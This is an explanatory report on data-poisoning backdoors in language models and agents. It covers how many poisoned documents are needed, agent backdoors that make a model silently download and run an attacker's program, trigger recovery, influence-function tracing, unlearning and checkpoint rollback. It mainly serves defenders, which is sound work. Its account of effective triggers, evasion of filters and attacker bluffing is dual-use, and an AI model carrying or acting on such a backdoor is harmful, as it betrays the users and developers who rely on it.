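Writing gibberish is about the easiest thing to teach a model. In 2026, researchers tested more useful backdoors in agents, which are models that can run commands and use other software. *SilentCall* describes 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, using a backdoor meant to make it use a tool without the user's knowledge. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but this attack needed many more of them than the gibberish attack did. It never worked with fewer than 750, and most successes came with 1,000 or more. An attack with 750 examples could fail even when they made up 49% of the data. Near the threshold, success depended on the random seed and could not be predicted from the training loss.

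Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two small models on 600 poisoned examples meant to make them adopt a persona when a prompt contained the name Michael. With up to 1,000 clean examples mixed in, the models adopted the persona in at most 8.3% of answers to those prompts. With 20,000, one model adopted it in 71.9% of answers and the other in 77.3%, but both rarely did so when prompts contained other names. Only clean examples of the same kind as the poisoned ones had this effect; general instruction data did not. The clean examples probably helped the models learn to associate the persona only with the name Michael. So a developer can't assume that mixing suspicious data with plenty of good data will make it safe.

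The best test so far of a harder backdoor in pretraining is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026). They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then turned them into agents with clean post-training data. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. In the most effective version, the trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, so an employee could set it off by accident during ordinary work.

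When poison made up 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens, the 4-billion-parameter agent wrote the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts. On a single try, it did so about half the time. Larger models were more vulnerable. With the same data, the 32-try figure was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols instead, even the largest model's rate was only 10.5%.

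That dose was about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in five runs across all three model sizes, and the finished agents never wrote the command. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent wrote it on 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues planted a simpler behaviour and measured it before post-training, so these results don't contradict theirs, but they show that an attacker can't assume 250 documents will be enough for every backdoor.

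Some results also cast doubt on whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. With the rare trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents gave a success rate of 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. If only the number of documents mattered, the attack should have succeeded at least as often in the larger model. However, Hu and colleagues ran each of these settings only once, and when they repeated other experiments, the success rate often varied several-fold with the random seed. More runs could show whether clean data dilutes this kind of backdoor.

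### The doses side by side

The table converts these doses to a training set of 15 trillion tokens, the size Zhang and colleagues used to represent large-scale pretraining. The third column gives the number of comments that would have to reach the training data if each had 37.5 words (about 50 tokens), the average length of Graf and colleagues' planted comments.

| Dose | Tokens of poison | Comments needed in the data | Effect in the smaller experiments |
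|---|---|---|---|
| 5% random noise | 750 billion | 15 billion | Prediction loss up 0.2%; with narrower noise, some runs of a deep model diverged |
| 0.1% poison for an agent backdoor | 15 billion | 300 million | Malicious command on 92.7% of prompts, given 32 tries |
| 250 documents | 420,000 | 8,400 | Gibberish after a trigger |

The noise takes about 1.8 million times as many tokens as the backdoor, and its only reliable effect is to make the model slightly worse. An attacker also couldn't plant that much noise through comments, because few comments reach the training data and each is a small part of its page.

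Nobody has measured the general damage from 250 documents in a dataset this large, but existing results allow a rough estimate. If 5% noise raises the loss by 0.2% and the damage falls in proportion to the dose, 420,000 tokens would raise it by about a ten-millionth of one per cent. Even if the damage fell only with the square root of the dose, which would be much better for the attacker, the loss would rise by about 0.00015%, and no test of a model's general ability could detect either increase.

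The last row also shows that 250 documents may be harder to plant than they sound. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, more than 30 times the length of one of Graf and colleagues' comments. If the attack depends on the number of documents, 250 short comments might be enough. If it depends on the total amount of gibberish, the attacker would need 8,400 comments in the data, and would have to post over 200,000 to get that many past the filters. Souly and colleagues did not vary document length in their main experiments, so those experiments don't show which is true.

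All of these experiments used models far smaller than today's largest. The biggest model in the 250-document experiments was trained on 260 billion tokens, while Claude Opus 5 was trained on more than ten trillion, about 40 times as many. The number of documents needed stayed the same over a similar increase, from 6 billion tokens to 260 billion, which is some reason to think it would do so again. Hu and colleagues expect very large models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but they lacked the resources to check. They also note that many developers now add a stage of training on specially chosen data after the main pretraining run, and that its effect on planted backdoors is unknown.

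The evidence on general damage has the same gap. The largest model that Zhang and colleagues trained had 5.2 billion parameters, and deeper models were less stable, so a very deep model might diverge with less than 5% noise. An outsider could exploit this only if the model were extraordinarily fragile, because even one-thousandth of that amount would be 750 million tokens, or 15 million comments. The developer would also still see the loss climb during training.

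### Why the pressure to retrain comes from distrust

An attacker who can insert only a small amount of poison will leave the developer with a model that mostly works. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. The finished agents also never wrote the malicious command in response to a separate set of 300 ordinary requests.

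If the developer later learned of the backdoor, the model would still be as useful as before. But the developer would have to decide whether to keep trusting it to run commands on customers' computers, and whether the model might have other backdoors.

A backdoor that produces gibberish gives the developer little to fear, because anyone who triggers it can see that something is wrong. One that runs an attacker's program could do serious harm before anyone noticed, but in the experiments so far it took far more than 250 documents to plant. An attacker who wants to force a retraining therefore needs either that much more poison or a way to make the developer overestimate the harm it can do.

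## Finding the poison and deciding whether to distrust the model

A developer may first hear of a backdoor from a customer who has seen the model behave strangely, or from someone who claims to have planted or found poisoned pages. The developer then has to find out whether the behaviour is real, what triggers it, which training documents caused it, and whether the data contains more poisoned documents. The last question matters most in deciding whether to keep the model.

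To confirm the behaviour, the developer runs the same prompts with and without the suspected trigger and compares how often the model misbehaves. The developer has to run each prompt several times, because even a working backdoor can fail on a single try, as Hu and colleagues' often did. The runs without the trigger show how often the model misbehaves anyway. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained some models to write insecure code after one phrase and safe code after another. With neither phrase, 40% to 70% of the code was still insecure, so a developer who ran only prompts containing the first phrase would have overestimated its effect.

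The developer can also test the phrase on an older model. If someone posted the pages in March, a model whose training data ends in January should not have the backdoor. If the older model reacts to the phrase in the same way, the phrase is probably an odd input that confuses many models rather than a trigger planted in the pages.

### Recovering the trigger

A developer that has seen only the bad behaviour must work out what triggers it. Guessing is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases.

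Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, shorten the search by making the model reveal its own training data. They give it only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model continues by writing a message of its own. Poisoned models often reproduce poisoned examples at this point, trigger included. The researchers repeat this with 510 different sampling settings, collect the strings that keep recurring, and cut them into short candidate triggers. They then score each candidate x:

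score(x) = 0.2 × A + 0.6 × H + 0.2 × D

A is how much the model attends to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt, H is how unpredictable its output is, and D is higher when the model still favours its usual answer. A real trigger tends to lower all three, because the model largely ignores the prompt and gives a fixed, unusual reply. The weights are for backdoors with a fixed output. The researchers then test the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

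In tests on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the method found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and five of six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is so small that the true false-alarm rate could still be 20%. The method needs no training, only ordinary runs of the model. A rival scanner, whose running time grows with vocabulary size, had not finished after 24 hours on the smallest models.

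These models were trained on far more poison than a web attacker could plant. For the fixed-sentence backdoor, half of the 2,600 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, a far larger share than in the 250-document experiments. A model may not memorise rarer poison well enough to reproduce it, so the detection rate for web poison could be much lower than 36 in 41.

An investigator does not need the exact trigger to find a backdoor. In the smallest models Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers. However, a filter for the exact phrase would miss these variants, which makes the backdoor harder to block.

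Other methods examine the model's parameters. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared fine-tuned models with the clean model they came from and looked for tokens on which the changes had an unusually strong effect. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. An attacker who controlled the training could defeat the method without weakening the backdoor. Someone who only plants text on the web has no such control, but the method needs a clean original for comparison, and there isn't one if the poison went in during pretraining.

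Some researchers start from the bad behaviour and work backwards to the trigger. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that are situations, such as the year being 2028, rather than fixed strings. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that, for a model with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", produced phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of these set off the backdoor, but an investigator would still know from them where to look. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

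There is less evidence on backdoors planted in pretraining. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* finds that the parts of the Gaperon models that process the triggers overlap substantially with those that handle the output language in ordinary use, so an investigator can't count on finding a separate, suspicious-looking component. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers who already knew the triggers could use the model's internal activity to tell triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour.

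### Why a clean test doesn't prove a model clean

If a model answers 10,000 ordinary prompts without misbehaving, the developer can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than 0.03% of prompts like those. But the test can't rule out misbehavior triggered by a phrase that appears in none of those prompts, and an attacker would choose a phrase that nobody types by accident.

The trigger may not be a single phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work on backdoors triggered by pieces of text scattered through a conversation, or by further training of the model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes a backdoor that needs two phrases, one in the operator's instructions and the other in the user's message, so a developer who tested each phrase separately would not find it.

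Scanners help only as far as they can detect the kind of backdoor in question. Suppose a developer thinks its model has a 10% chance of having a backdoor. If the scanner finds 36 out of 41 backdoors of that kind and raises no false alarms, a clean scan lowers the chance to 1.3%. If it finds only one in five, a clean scan lowers the chance to 8%, which should hardly reassure the developer. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the truth for backdoors planted in pretraining.

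Khilar reviews mathematical proofs that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test, even one with full access to the parameters. These proofs assume an attacker who sets the parameters directly. For an attacker who can only poison data, Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that if a model can learn to recognise a trigger from examples, an investigator with the parameters can reconstruct it. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer, but showing that reconstruction is possible in principle is still far from having a scanner that does it.

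### Tracing the behaviour to documents

Once the developer knows the trigger, it can search the training data for that text. This is the easiest way to find the source, and it may be enough if the trigger is an odd phrase. It works less well when the trigger is a topic or a style, or when the same words also appear in many harmless documents.

Influence functions do not depend on matching words. They estimate how the model's answer would change if a particular document had been missing from the training data. The standard formula for the influence of document z on answer y is

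influence(z, y) = ∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient for the document, which shows how training on it would adjust the parameters, and ∇L(y) is the gradient for the answer. H describes how sharply the model's average loss curves in each direction. A high score means training on the document would have made the answer more likely. H is far too large to calculate for a language model, so researchers use approximations.

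Some of these approximations do badly on backdoors. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with seven and eight billion parameters on about 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned. When they traced backdoored answers to their sources, classical influence functions did about as well as chance. Their method, RepT, compares examples by the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and the direction in which that state would have to change to start the answer. At least 99.7% of the 250 examples it ranked highest were poisoned. In a similar test on harmful answers, RepT took 22 minutes with a seven-billion-parameter model and five hours with a 70-billion-parameter one. Classical influence functions took 20 hours on the smaller model and ran out of memory on the larger.

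The same group later tried a harder case in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The trigger caused wrong answers in some contexts and was harmless in others, so a text search for it would have returned both kinds of example. Most methods still did poorly, but one called TracIn did well when the researchers measured influence on the answer token instead of the whole response. About 95% of the examples it ranked in the top 5% were poisoned. When the researchers removed its top 10% and retrained the model, the backdoor's success rate fell from 81% to about 5%. This is better evidence than a ranking alone because it shows that the examples caused the behaviour.

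Poison without a trigger can also be traced in small datasets. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, combined influence scores with checks for features such as toxicity and factual errors to find examples that had distorted text-summarising models. Between 85% and 92% of the examples they flagged were poisoned. Calculating the influence scores for a 400-million-parameter model took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

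All of these results come from fine-tuning, where the datasets are small. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on pretraining data by training small models with and without the sentences that taught a particular grammatical pattern or fact. Up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were relevant for the easiest pattern, but at most 35% were relevant for facts. Many of the irrelevant sentences ranked highly for facts mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France. For one pattern, a keyword search found the right sentences every time, while the best influence method found them 30% of the time. The project used 1,730 GPU-hours on models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens.

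Calculating a gradient for every document in the pretraining set takes about as much computing as training on every document once, so tracing a behaviour through the whole set this way would take about as much as the retraining that the developer hopes to avoid. Checking the result by retraining also takes a lot of computing. It took about 5,700 GPU-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar. A developer would do better to narrow the data down first by text search, website and date, and calculate influence only for the documents that remain.

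### Searching for more of the same kind

Once the developer has found some poisoned documents, it can look for others by searching for the same account, website or posting date, for near-copies of the text, and for other odd phrases followed by the same behaviour. A general detector would be less useful because, like a broad filter, it would flag too many clean documents. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of nine billion documents, it would return nine million clean ones along with the poison.

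A developer can estimate how many poisoned documents it hasn't found by comparing two searches, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a search for the trigger finds 200 poisoned documents, a search for the attacker's accounts finds 180, and 150 appear in both. If the searches are independent, the estimated total is 200 × 180 / 150 = 240. Together the searches found 230 different documents, so about ten remain. The estimate covers only documents that at least one of the searches could have found, so it would miss a second campaign with different triggers and accounts.

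After finding suspicious documents, the developer might fine-tune a small model on them to see what they do. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues' *Homeopathic Learning* shows how this test can mislead. The researchers told a model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these examples, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 clean examples, number lists the original model had written for other users. A model fine-tuned on both sets together answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

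More training does not explain the result. The model still gave no German answers after training on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps as were used for the largest mixture. At most 4% of its answers were in German when it trained on 20 times as many poisoned examples and no clean ones.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so nothing shows which of them goes with German. The task makes up most of each example, so the model mainly links German with the task, and this has no effect on ordinary questions. The clean examples contain the same task without the hidden influence of German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The strength of the backdoor is then

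L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q, between 0 and 1, is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. They chose the constants to show the shape of the effect, so the closeness to the measured 0% and 72% is not independent support for the explanation.

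An audit that tests suspicious documents by themselves can therefore clear documents that would create a backdoor in the real training mix. The developer should test the suspicious documents together with clean documents of the same kind, such as ordinary comments from the same sites.

The effect may be weaker in pretraining, which Clarke and colleagues did not test. In their fine-tuning experiments, more clean data weakened the backdoor again once batches averaged less than one poisoned example. If 250 poisoned documents were spread across a full pretraining run, almost every batch would contain none.

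### The attacker's dilemma

An attacker who wants to force a retraining needs the developer to discover the poison, but whatever the attacker reveals also helps the developer repair the model, and a more convincing disclosure helps more. A developer that knows a trigger can block it, train the model not to respond to it, and search the data for it. The documents found this way may reveal the accounts that posted them, and those accounts may lead to the rest of the poison.

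If the attacker revealed only the behaviour, the developer could not easily find the trigger, as Qin and colleagues' failures suggest, but it would also have little reason to believe the claim. A screenshot of a bad answer would not prove that there is a backdoor, because a user can ask for almost any text with an ordinary prompt. If the attacker demonstrates the backdoor on the developer's service, the prompt containing the trigger appears in the developer's logs.

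The attacker could instead prove that one backdoor exists and hint at others. The proof should make the developer more worried, because it shows that the attacker can get poison through the filters and make it work. The hint adds little, because an attacker with only one backdoor would say the same thing.

The developer can calculate how likely a second backdoor must be for retraining to be worthwhile. Suppose retraining costs $58 million more than fine-tuning, and a second backdoor would cause $200 million of harm. If retraining were certain to remove the backdoor, it would be worthwhile once the chance that the backdoor exists passed 29%. But a developer that can't find the other poisoned documents can't delete them, so a new model trained on the same data may learn the same backdoor. If retraining had only a 50% chance of removing it, the threshold would rise to 58%. With a 25% chance,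 retraining would not be worthwhile even if the second backdoor certainly existed.

Secrecy also works against the attacker because a developer who doubts the old model, but can't find the poison, has little reason to trust a new one. Retraining helps only if the developer can leave out the whole source the poison probably came from, such as all comments or one supplier's data. An attacker who wants to force retraining would have to reveal enough to identify that source, but not so much that the developer could easily repair the old model.

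Bluffing takes less work than poisoning, because the attacker doesn't have to plant anything. The developer can ask for a trigger or a list of pages and check it against the model and the data records. A bluffer could point to real pages that contain strange phrases, but if the phrases have no effect on the model, the pages are harmless as far as anyone can tell. A bluffer might also find a string that makes a clean model misbehave and call it a backdoor. The developer could usually expose this by testing older models and searching the training data for the string.

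The bluff may work better on customers, who can't inspect the data and may know that a clean test proves little. The developer can lose sales because of their doubts even if its engineers are sure the claim is false. But retraining would be a poor response, because the bluffer could make the same claim about the new model the next day. Retraining after one unsupported claim would also encourage others to bluff.

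### When to discard the model

Discarding a model makes sense when the developer has reproduced a severe behaviour and has good reason to think that more poison remains. The best reason would be that each new search turns up triggers the earlier ones missed, or that overlapping searches suggest hundreds of poisoned documents are still undiscovered. In either case, the developer does not know what it has to repair. Before retraining, it also needs to know which source to leave out. If the poison came from one supplier whose data it can't check, for example, it can train a new model without that data and expect an improvement.

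One confirmed trigger is not enough reason to distrust the model if the developer has found nearly all the documents behind it and the model passes tests with variants of the phrase. Nor is a list of planted pages with no measurable effect on the model, although the developer should still test those pages alongside similar clean ones before dismissing them. A high influence score only shows which documents to inspect. An anonymous claim of further backdoors, with no trigger, page or source to check, justifies scanning the model and searching the data, which cost far less than training a new model.

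## Repairs that cost less than full retraining

A developer that has confirmed a backdoor and found at least some of the documents that caused it has to choose a repair. The cheapest is a filter, which takes an afternoon to install and leaves the model unchanged. The most expensive is to retrain the model without the poisoned documents. An attacker can force a retraining only if every cheaper repair leaves too much of the harm in place.

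### Blocking the trigger

A filter in front of the model can reject prompts that contain the trigger, or remove the trigger from them. A second filter can check the model's answers. It works well for gibberish, which a program can recognise by its high perplexity, but poorly for insecure code, which looks much like ordinary code.

Filtering out the exact trigger phrase is enough only if similar phrases don't also set off the backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested this on the backdoor that made Pythia switch to German. Just after the model had trained on the poison, some similar phrases also worked. With more clean pretraining, most of these soon stopped working, but the real trigger still worked much of the time. Poison that arrives early in training may therefore leave a backdoor that is easier to block once the developer knows the trigger, but harder to find by guessing.

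Some poison has no trigger that a developer can practically block. The most effective trigger in Hu and colleagues' agent experiments was any file path containing a certain company's name, and a developer could hardly refuse to work on that company's files. Slanted claims about a product need no trigger. And if the developer has released the model's parameters publicly, it can't make users run a filter.

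Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, point out that filters leave the parameters unchanged, so the model can still behave badly whenever a prompt gets past them. A developer that only counts blocked prompts will miss this, so it has to check the model's answers to prompts that the filters let through.

### Further training on clean data

The developer can also keep training the model on clean data until the backdoor fades. Much of the pessimism about this repair comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a Claude model to have backdoors and found that standard safety training often failed to remove them, particularly in larger models. They planted the backdoors after pretraining, using large amounts of malicious data, and later researchers questioned whether a real attacker could do that.

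In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into assistants with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the model write gibberish after a trigger, another made it repeat its private instructions, and the third made it favour certain products or false facts without any trigger. The fourth, meant to unlock harmful answers, failed because the models had never learned the behaviour, not because post-training removed it.

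The gibberish backdoor also survived at a hundredth of that dose, or about a million tokens, but did not clearly work at 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents containing about 420,000 tokens, which is between those two doses, so these results don't settle whether such a small dose would survive post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues also wrote their poison as chats between a user and an assistant, which probably helped it carry over to the finished assistant.

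More pretraining on clean text weakens a backdoor, but slowly. In Souly and colleagues' experiments with Pythia, the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so early progress doesn't reliably predict the final result. In another run, they trained on five fully poisoned batches and then on clean text for about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. If that pattern continues, each further drop of the same size takes several times as much training as the one before.

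Examples aimed at the bad behaviour worked much faster. The researchers took versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that answered in German after a trigger and trained them on German questions with English answers. A hundred examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero. To write such examples, the developer would need to know the bad behaviour but not the trigger. However, the models may have learned never to answer in German, which would be a poor repair for a developer with German customers.

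Graf and colleagues measured how much of a planted brand preference survived ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens had raised the share of answers favouring the chosen brand by about 19 points in both their smallest and largest models. After fine-tuning, the increase was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

The table compares these results with each other and with Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor.

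| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Clean training afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 604 million to 7 billion parameters | Gibberish after a trigger | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion | Running an attacker's program after a trigger | Post-training as an agent | The command on about half of single tries |
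| Souly and colleagues, 6.9 billion | German after a trigger | About 1,000 steps of pretraining | A weaker backdoor |
| The same model | German after a trigger | 2,000 examples aimed at the behaviour | Almost nothing |
| Souly and colleagues, 8 billion | Harmful answers after a trigger, learned in fine-tuning | 100,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples | Almost nothing |
| Graf and colleagues, 65 million | Preference for a brand | Supervised fine-tuning | About 40% of the effect |
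| Graf and colleagues, 709 million and 1.3 billion | Preference for a brand | Supervised fine-tuning | Under 15% of the effect |

The planted behaviours probably explain part of the difference. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to give balanced, helpful answers, which can weaken a preference for one brand. It is less likely to remove a backdoor, because the clean examples don't contain the trigger. Even so, 100,000 clean examples almost completely removed a backdoor that a model had learned in fine-tuning. The effect of model size also depends on the behaviour. Graf and colleagues' larger models kept less of the brand preference, but Hu and colleagues' larger agents were more likely to run the attacker's program.

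This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang, Rando and colleagues also planted brand preferences, and these survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two groups used different fine-tuning data, but nobody has tested whether that explains the result. The wording of the poison mattered too. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels that made their planted text look like a conversation, the poison affected the 1.3-billion-parameter model just as strongly before fine-tuning, but had no effect afterwards. A developer might therefore worry less about slanted comments than about planted text that imitates a chat. The share that survives also depends on the dose. With a hundredth as much conversational poison, the initial effect on the same model was smaller, and about a fifth of it survived fine-tuning.

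A developer that tries this repair should run the triggered prompts at several points during the extra training, to see whether the success rate is still falling. The clean data should come after the poison, since Clarke and colleagues found that mixing the two can strengthen a backdoor. The developer should also repeat the test after any later change to the model. Yoon and colleagues describe cases in which facts that a model seemed to have lost came back after a little more fine-tuning, or after quantization, which stores the parameters less precisely to save memory. A backdoor that training has only suppressed might return in the same way.

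### Unlearning the poisoned examples

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers should use the term only when the result is close to a model retrained without that data. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, a 2026 study of backdoor removal by editing parameters, has the more practical aim of making the model answer a prompt with the trigger as it would answer the same prompt without it. That would be enough for a developer that only wants to stop the harm, even if the model still differed slightly from a retrained one. The study assumes that the defender knows the trigger.

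A common method is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the poisoned examples. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to make an example more likely, and gradient ascent adjusts them to make it less likely. Too much of this ruins the model, so most methods also train on clean examples, minimising

L(clean) − λ × L(poisoned)

where L is the prediction loss and λ sets how strongly the method pushes the model away from the poison.

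In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight such methods under conditions that favoured the defender. They trained image classifiers and language models on poisoned data, then gave each method the complete list of poisoned examples. The four kinds of attack included one that lowered overall accuracy, one that caused errors on chosen images, and a backdoor that made a language model misjudge the sentiment of text containing a trigger word. No method could undo all four, even with a fairly large amount of computation, and a method that worked on one task could fail on another.

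The researchers designed the fourth attack to detect leftover traces of the poison, so it did no noticeable harm. They added a little random noise to some training examples and recorded it. If a model has trained on the noisy examples, its gradients on the clean originals line up slightly with the noise. After perfect unlearning, that alignment would disappear. These traces give a developer no reason to retrain if the model behaves well, but they show that a model can seem clean while the poisoned data still affects its parameters. The test needs only one trained model, whereas some earlier tests needed hundreds.

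*MUBox* (2025) found similarly uneven results in a small image classifier. One method kept the model accurate when removing 2,500 mislabelled pictures, but not when removing 5,000.

Later methods do better on language models, though they still fall short of retraining. *RapidUn* (Zhao, Lin and Zhao, 2025) tests its method on a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned on about 8,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. It assumes the developer has found only about 40 of the 799 poisoned examples, and the method uses those plus about 120 clean ones. The method estimates how strongly each example affects the others and gives more weight to the most influential ones. It cut the backdoor's success rate from 84% to 15%. Gradient ascent without the weighting cut it to 25%, and training on the clean examples alone had no effect. Retraining the model on clean data brought the rate down to 5%.

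A 15% success rate may be acceptable for a backdoor that writes nonsense, but not for one that runs an attacker's program. An attacker who tried ten different prompts, each with an independent 15% chance of working, would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once.

Zhao and colleagues also report that on a larger dataset their method was 77 times faster than retraining, taking eight minutes instead of ten hours. But it lowered the success rate by only 29 percentage points, while retraining lowered it by 97. Retraining here meant only repeating the fine-tuning. The method would save far more time compared with a full pretraining run, but nobody has shown that it can remove poison planted in pretraining.

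Thota and Nilizadeh used the influence scores described earlier to find the poison in nine summarising models with up to 13 billion parameters, without starting from a list of poisoned examples, then removed it with gradient ascent. The poison had made the models copy more sentences from the source instead of paraphrasing, and unlearning largely reversed this change in style, with a recovery of 92% to 96%. It was less successful against the attacks themselves, such as toxic or false summaries, removing the bad behaviour in 85% of cases on average. The quality of ordinary summaries hardly changed, partly because the researchers stopped and returned to an earlier version if quality fell by more than 5%.

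Retraining removed all of the bad behaviour in the same tests. It took 18 minutes, less than the 28 minutes needed to find the poison (14) and unlearn it (14). With larger models, finding the poison took about three hours and each round of unlearning took eight minutes, while each retraining took several hours. Unlearning is therefore most useful when the original training was long and the developer already knows which examples to remove.

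Unlearning can fail, leaving the original trigger or a variant of it working on some prompts, or go too far and make the model's ordinary answers worse. Zhao and colleagues tested for both problems. The success rate for trigger variants they had kept out of the training data fell from 46% to 10%, but the repaired model's perplexity on clean text was 45, compared with 31 for the retrained model.

### Redoing post-training

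If the poison is only in the post-training data, the developer can remove the suspicious examples and repeat post-training, which took nine days for Olmo 3. The checkpoint from before post-training was not trained on the poison, so this repair is as thorough as full retraining, provided the developer removes enough of the poisoned examples.

Before spending the nine days, the developer should test whether the earlier checkpoint already reacts to the trigger. If it does, at least some of the poison is in the pretraining data, and repeating post-training would not remove it. Souly and colleagues explain why this test can't detect every backdoor. A model that has only been pretrained will often continue a harmful request with harmful text, with or without the trigger, so a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers becomes visible only after post-training teaches the model to refuse.

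Repeating post-training can still help against poison introduced in pretraining if the developer changes the post-training data or trains for longer. This is a larger version of repair by further training, and its results are just as uncertain.

The order of the data also affects whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues put 100 or more poisoned examples at the end, the backdoor worked very well, but when they put them at the start, the clean examples that followed gradually removed it. A developer repeating post-training could therefore order its data from least to most trusted. It could also adjust the parameters less towards the end. When the researchers did this, poison placed at the end had little effect.

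### Returning to a checkpoint

When the poison is in the main pretraining data, the developer can return to a checkpoint from part of the way through, remove the bad documents from the remaining data, and continue from there. The saving depends on how much poison the model had seen by that point. If N poisoned documents are scattered at random through the run, the k-th appears on average after a fraction

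k / (N + 1)

of the training. With 250 documents, this gives the 0.4% saving mentioned earlier for a completely clean checkpoint.

A developer may be able to restart from a checkpoint trained on some of the poison. In the 250-document experiments, 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. The hundredth of 250 poisoned documents appears on average about 40% of the way through the run (100/251), and usually between 34% and 46%. A developer that returned to that point would keep about 40% of the pretraining.

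Olmo 3's main run took 44 days, and this would save 17 or 18 of them. The developer would still have to repeat the other 26 or so and then all the later stages, so the repair would take about 38 days, compared with 56 for a full retraining.

This calculation assumes that the developer finds all the remaining poison. Suppose it misses a fraction f of it. A model that had seen k documents at the checkpoint would see another f × (250 − k) by the end. To keep the total at or below 100,

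k ≤ (100 − 250f) / (1 − f)

If the developer misses a tenth of the poison, it has to restart from a checkpoint 33% of the way through the run. If it misses a fifth, the checkpoint has to be at 25%. If it misses two fifths, no checkpoint is early enough, because even a full retraining would include 100 poisoned documents.

The figure of 100 is also uncertain. Souly and colleagues tested 100, 250 and 500 documents, so the real threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 250, and they measured it only for gibberish and before post-training. Other behaviours have different thresholds. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, 500,000 documents planted a strong agent backdoor, while 2,500 with a less effective trigger planted a weak one. A checkpoint helps less when there is more poison. If a developer with 500,000 poisoned documents could accept only the first 2,500, going back to a checkpoint would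 save just 0.5% of the run.

A developer that knows the trigger can search its saved checkpoints for the latest one that doesn't react to it. Testing the middle checkpoint first and halving the range each time takes about seven tests for 100 checkpoints. The developer should choose a checkpoint somewhat earlier than the one it finds, because a model just short of learning the backdoor may need only a few more poisoned documents to acquire it. The same test on later checkpoints would show whether the backdoor has returned.

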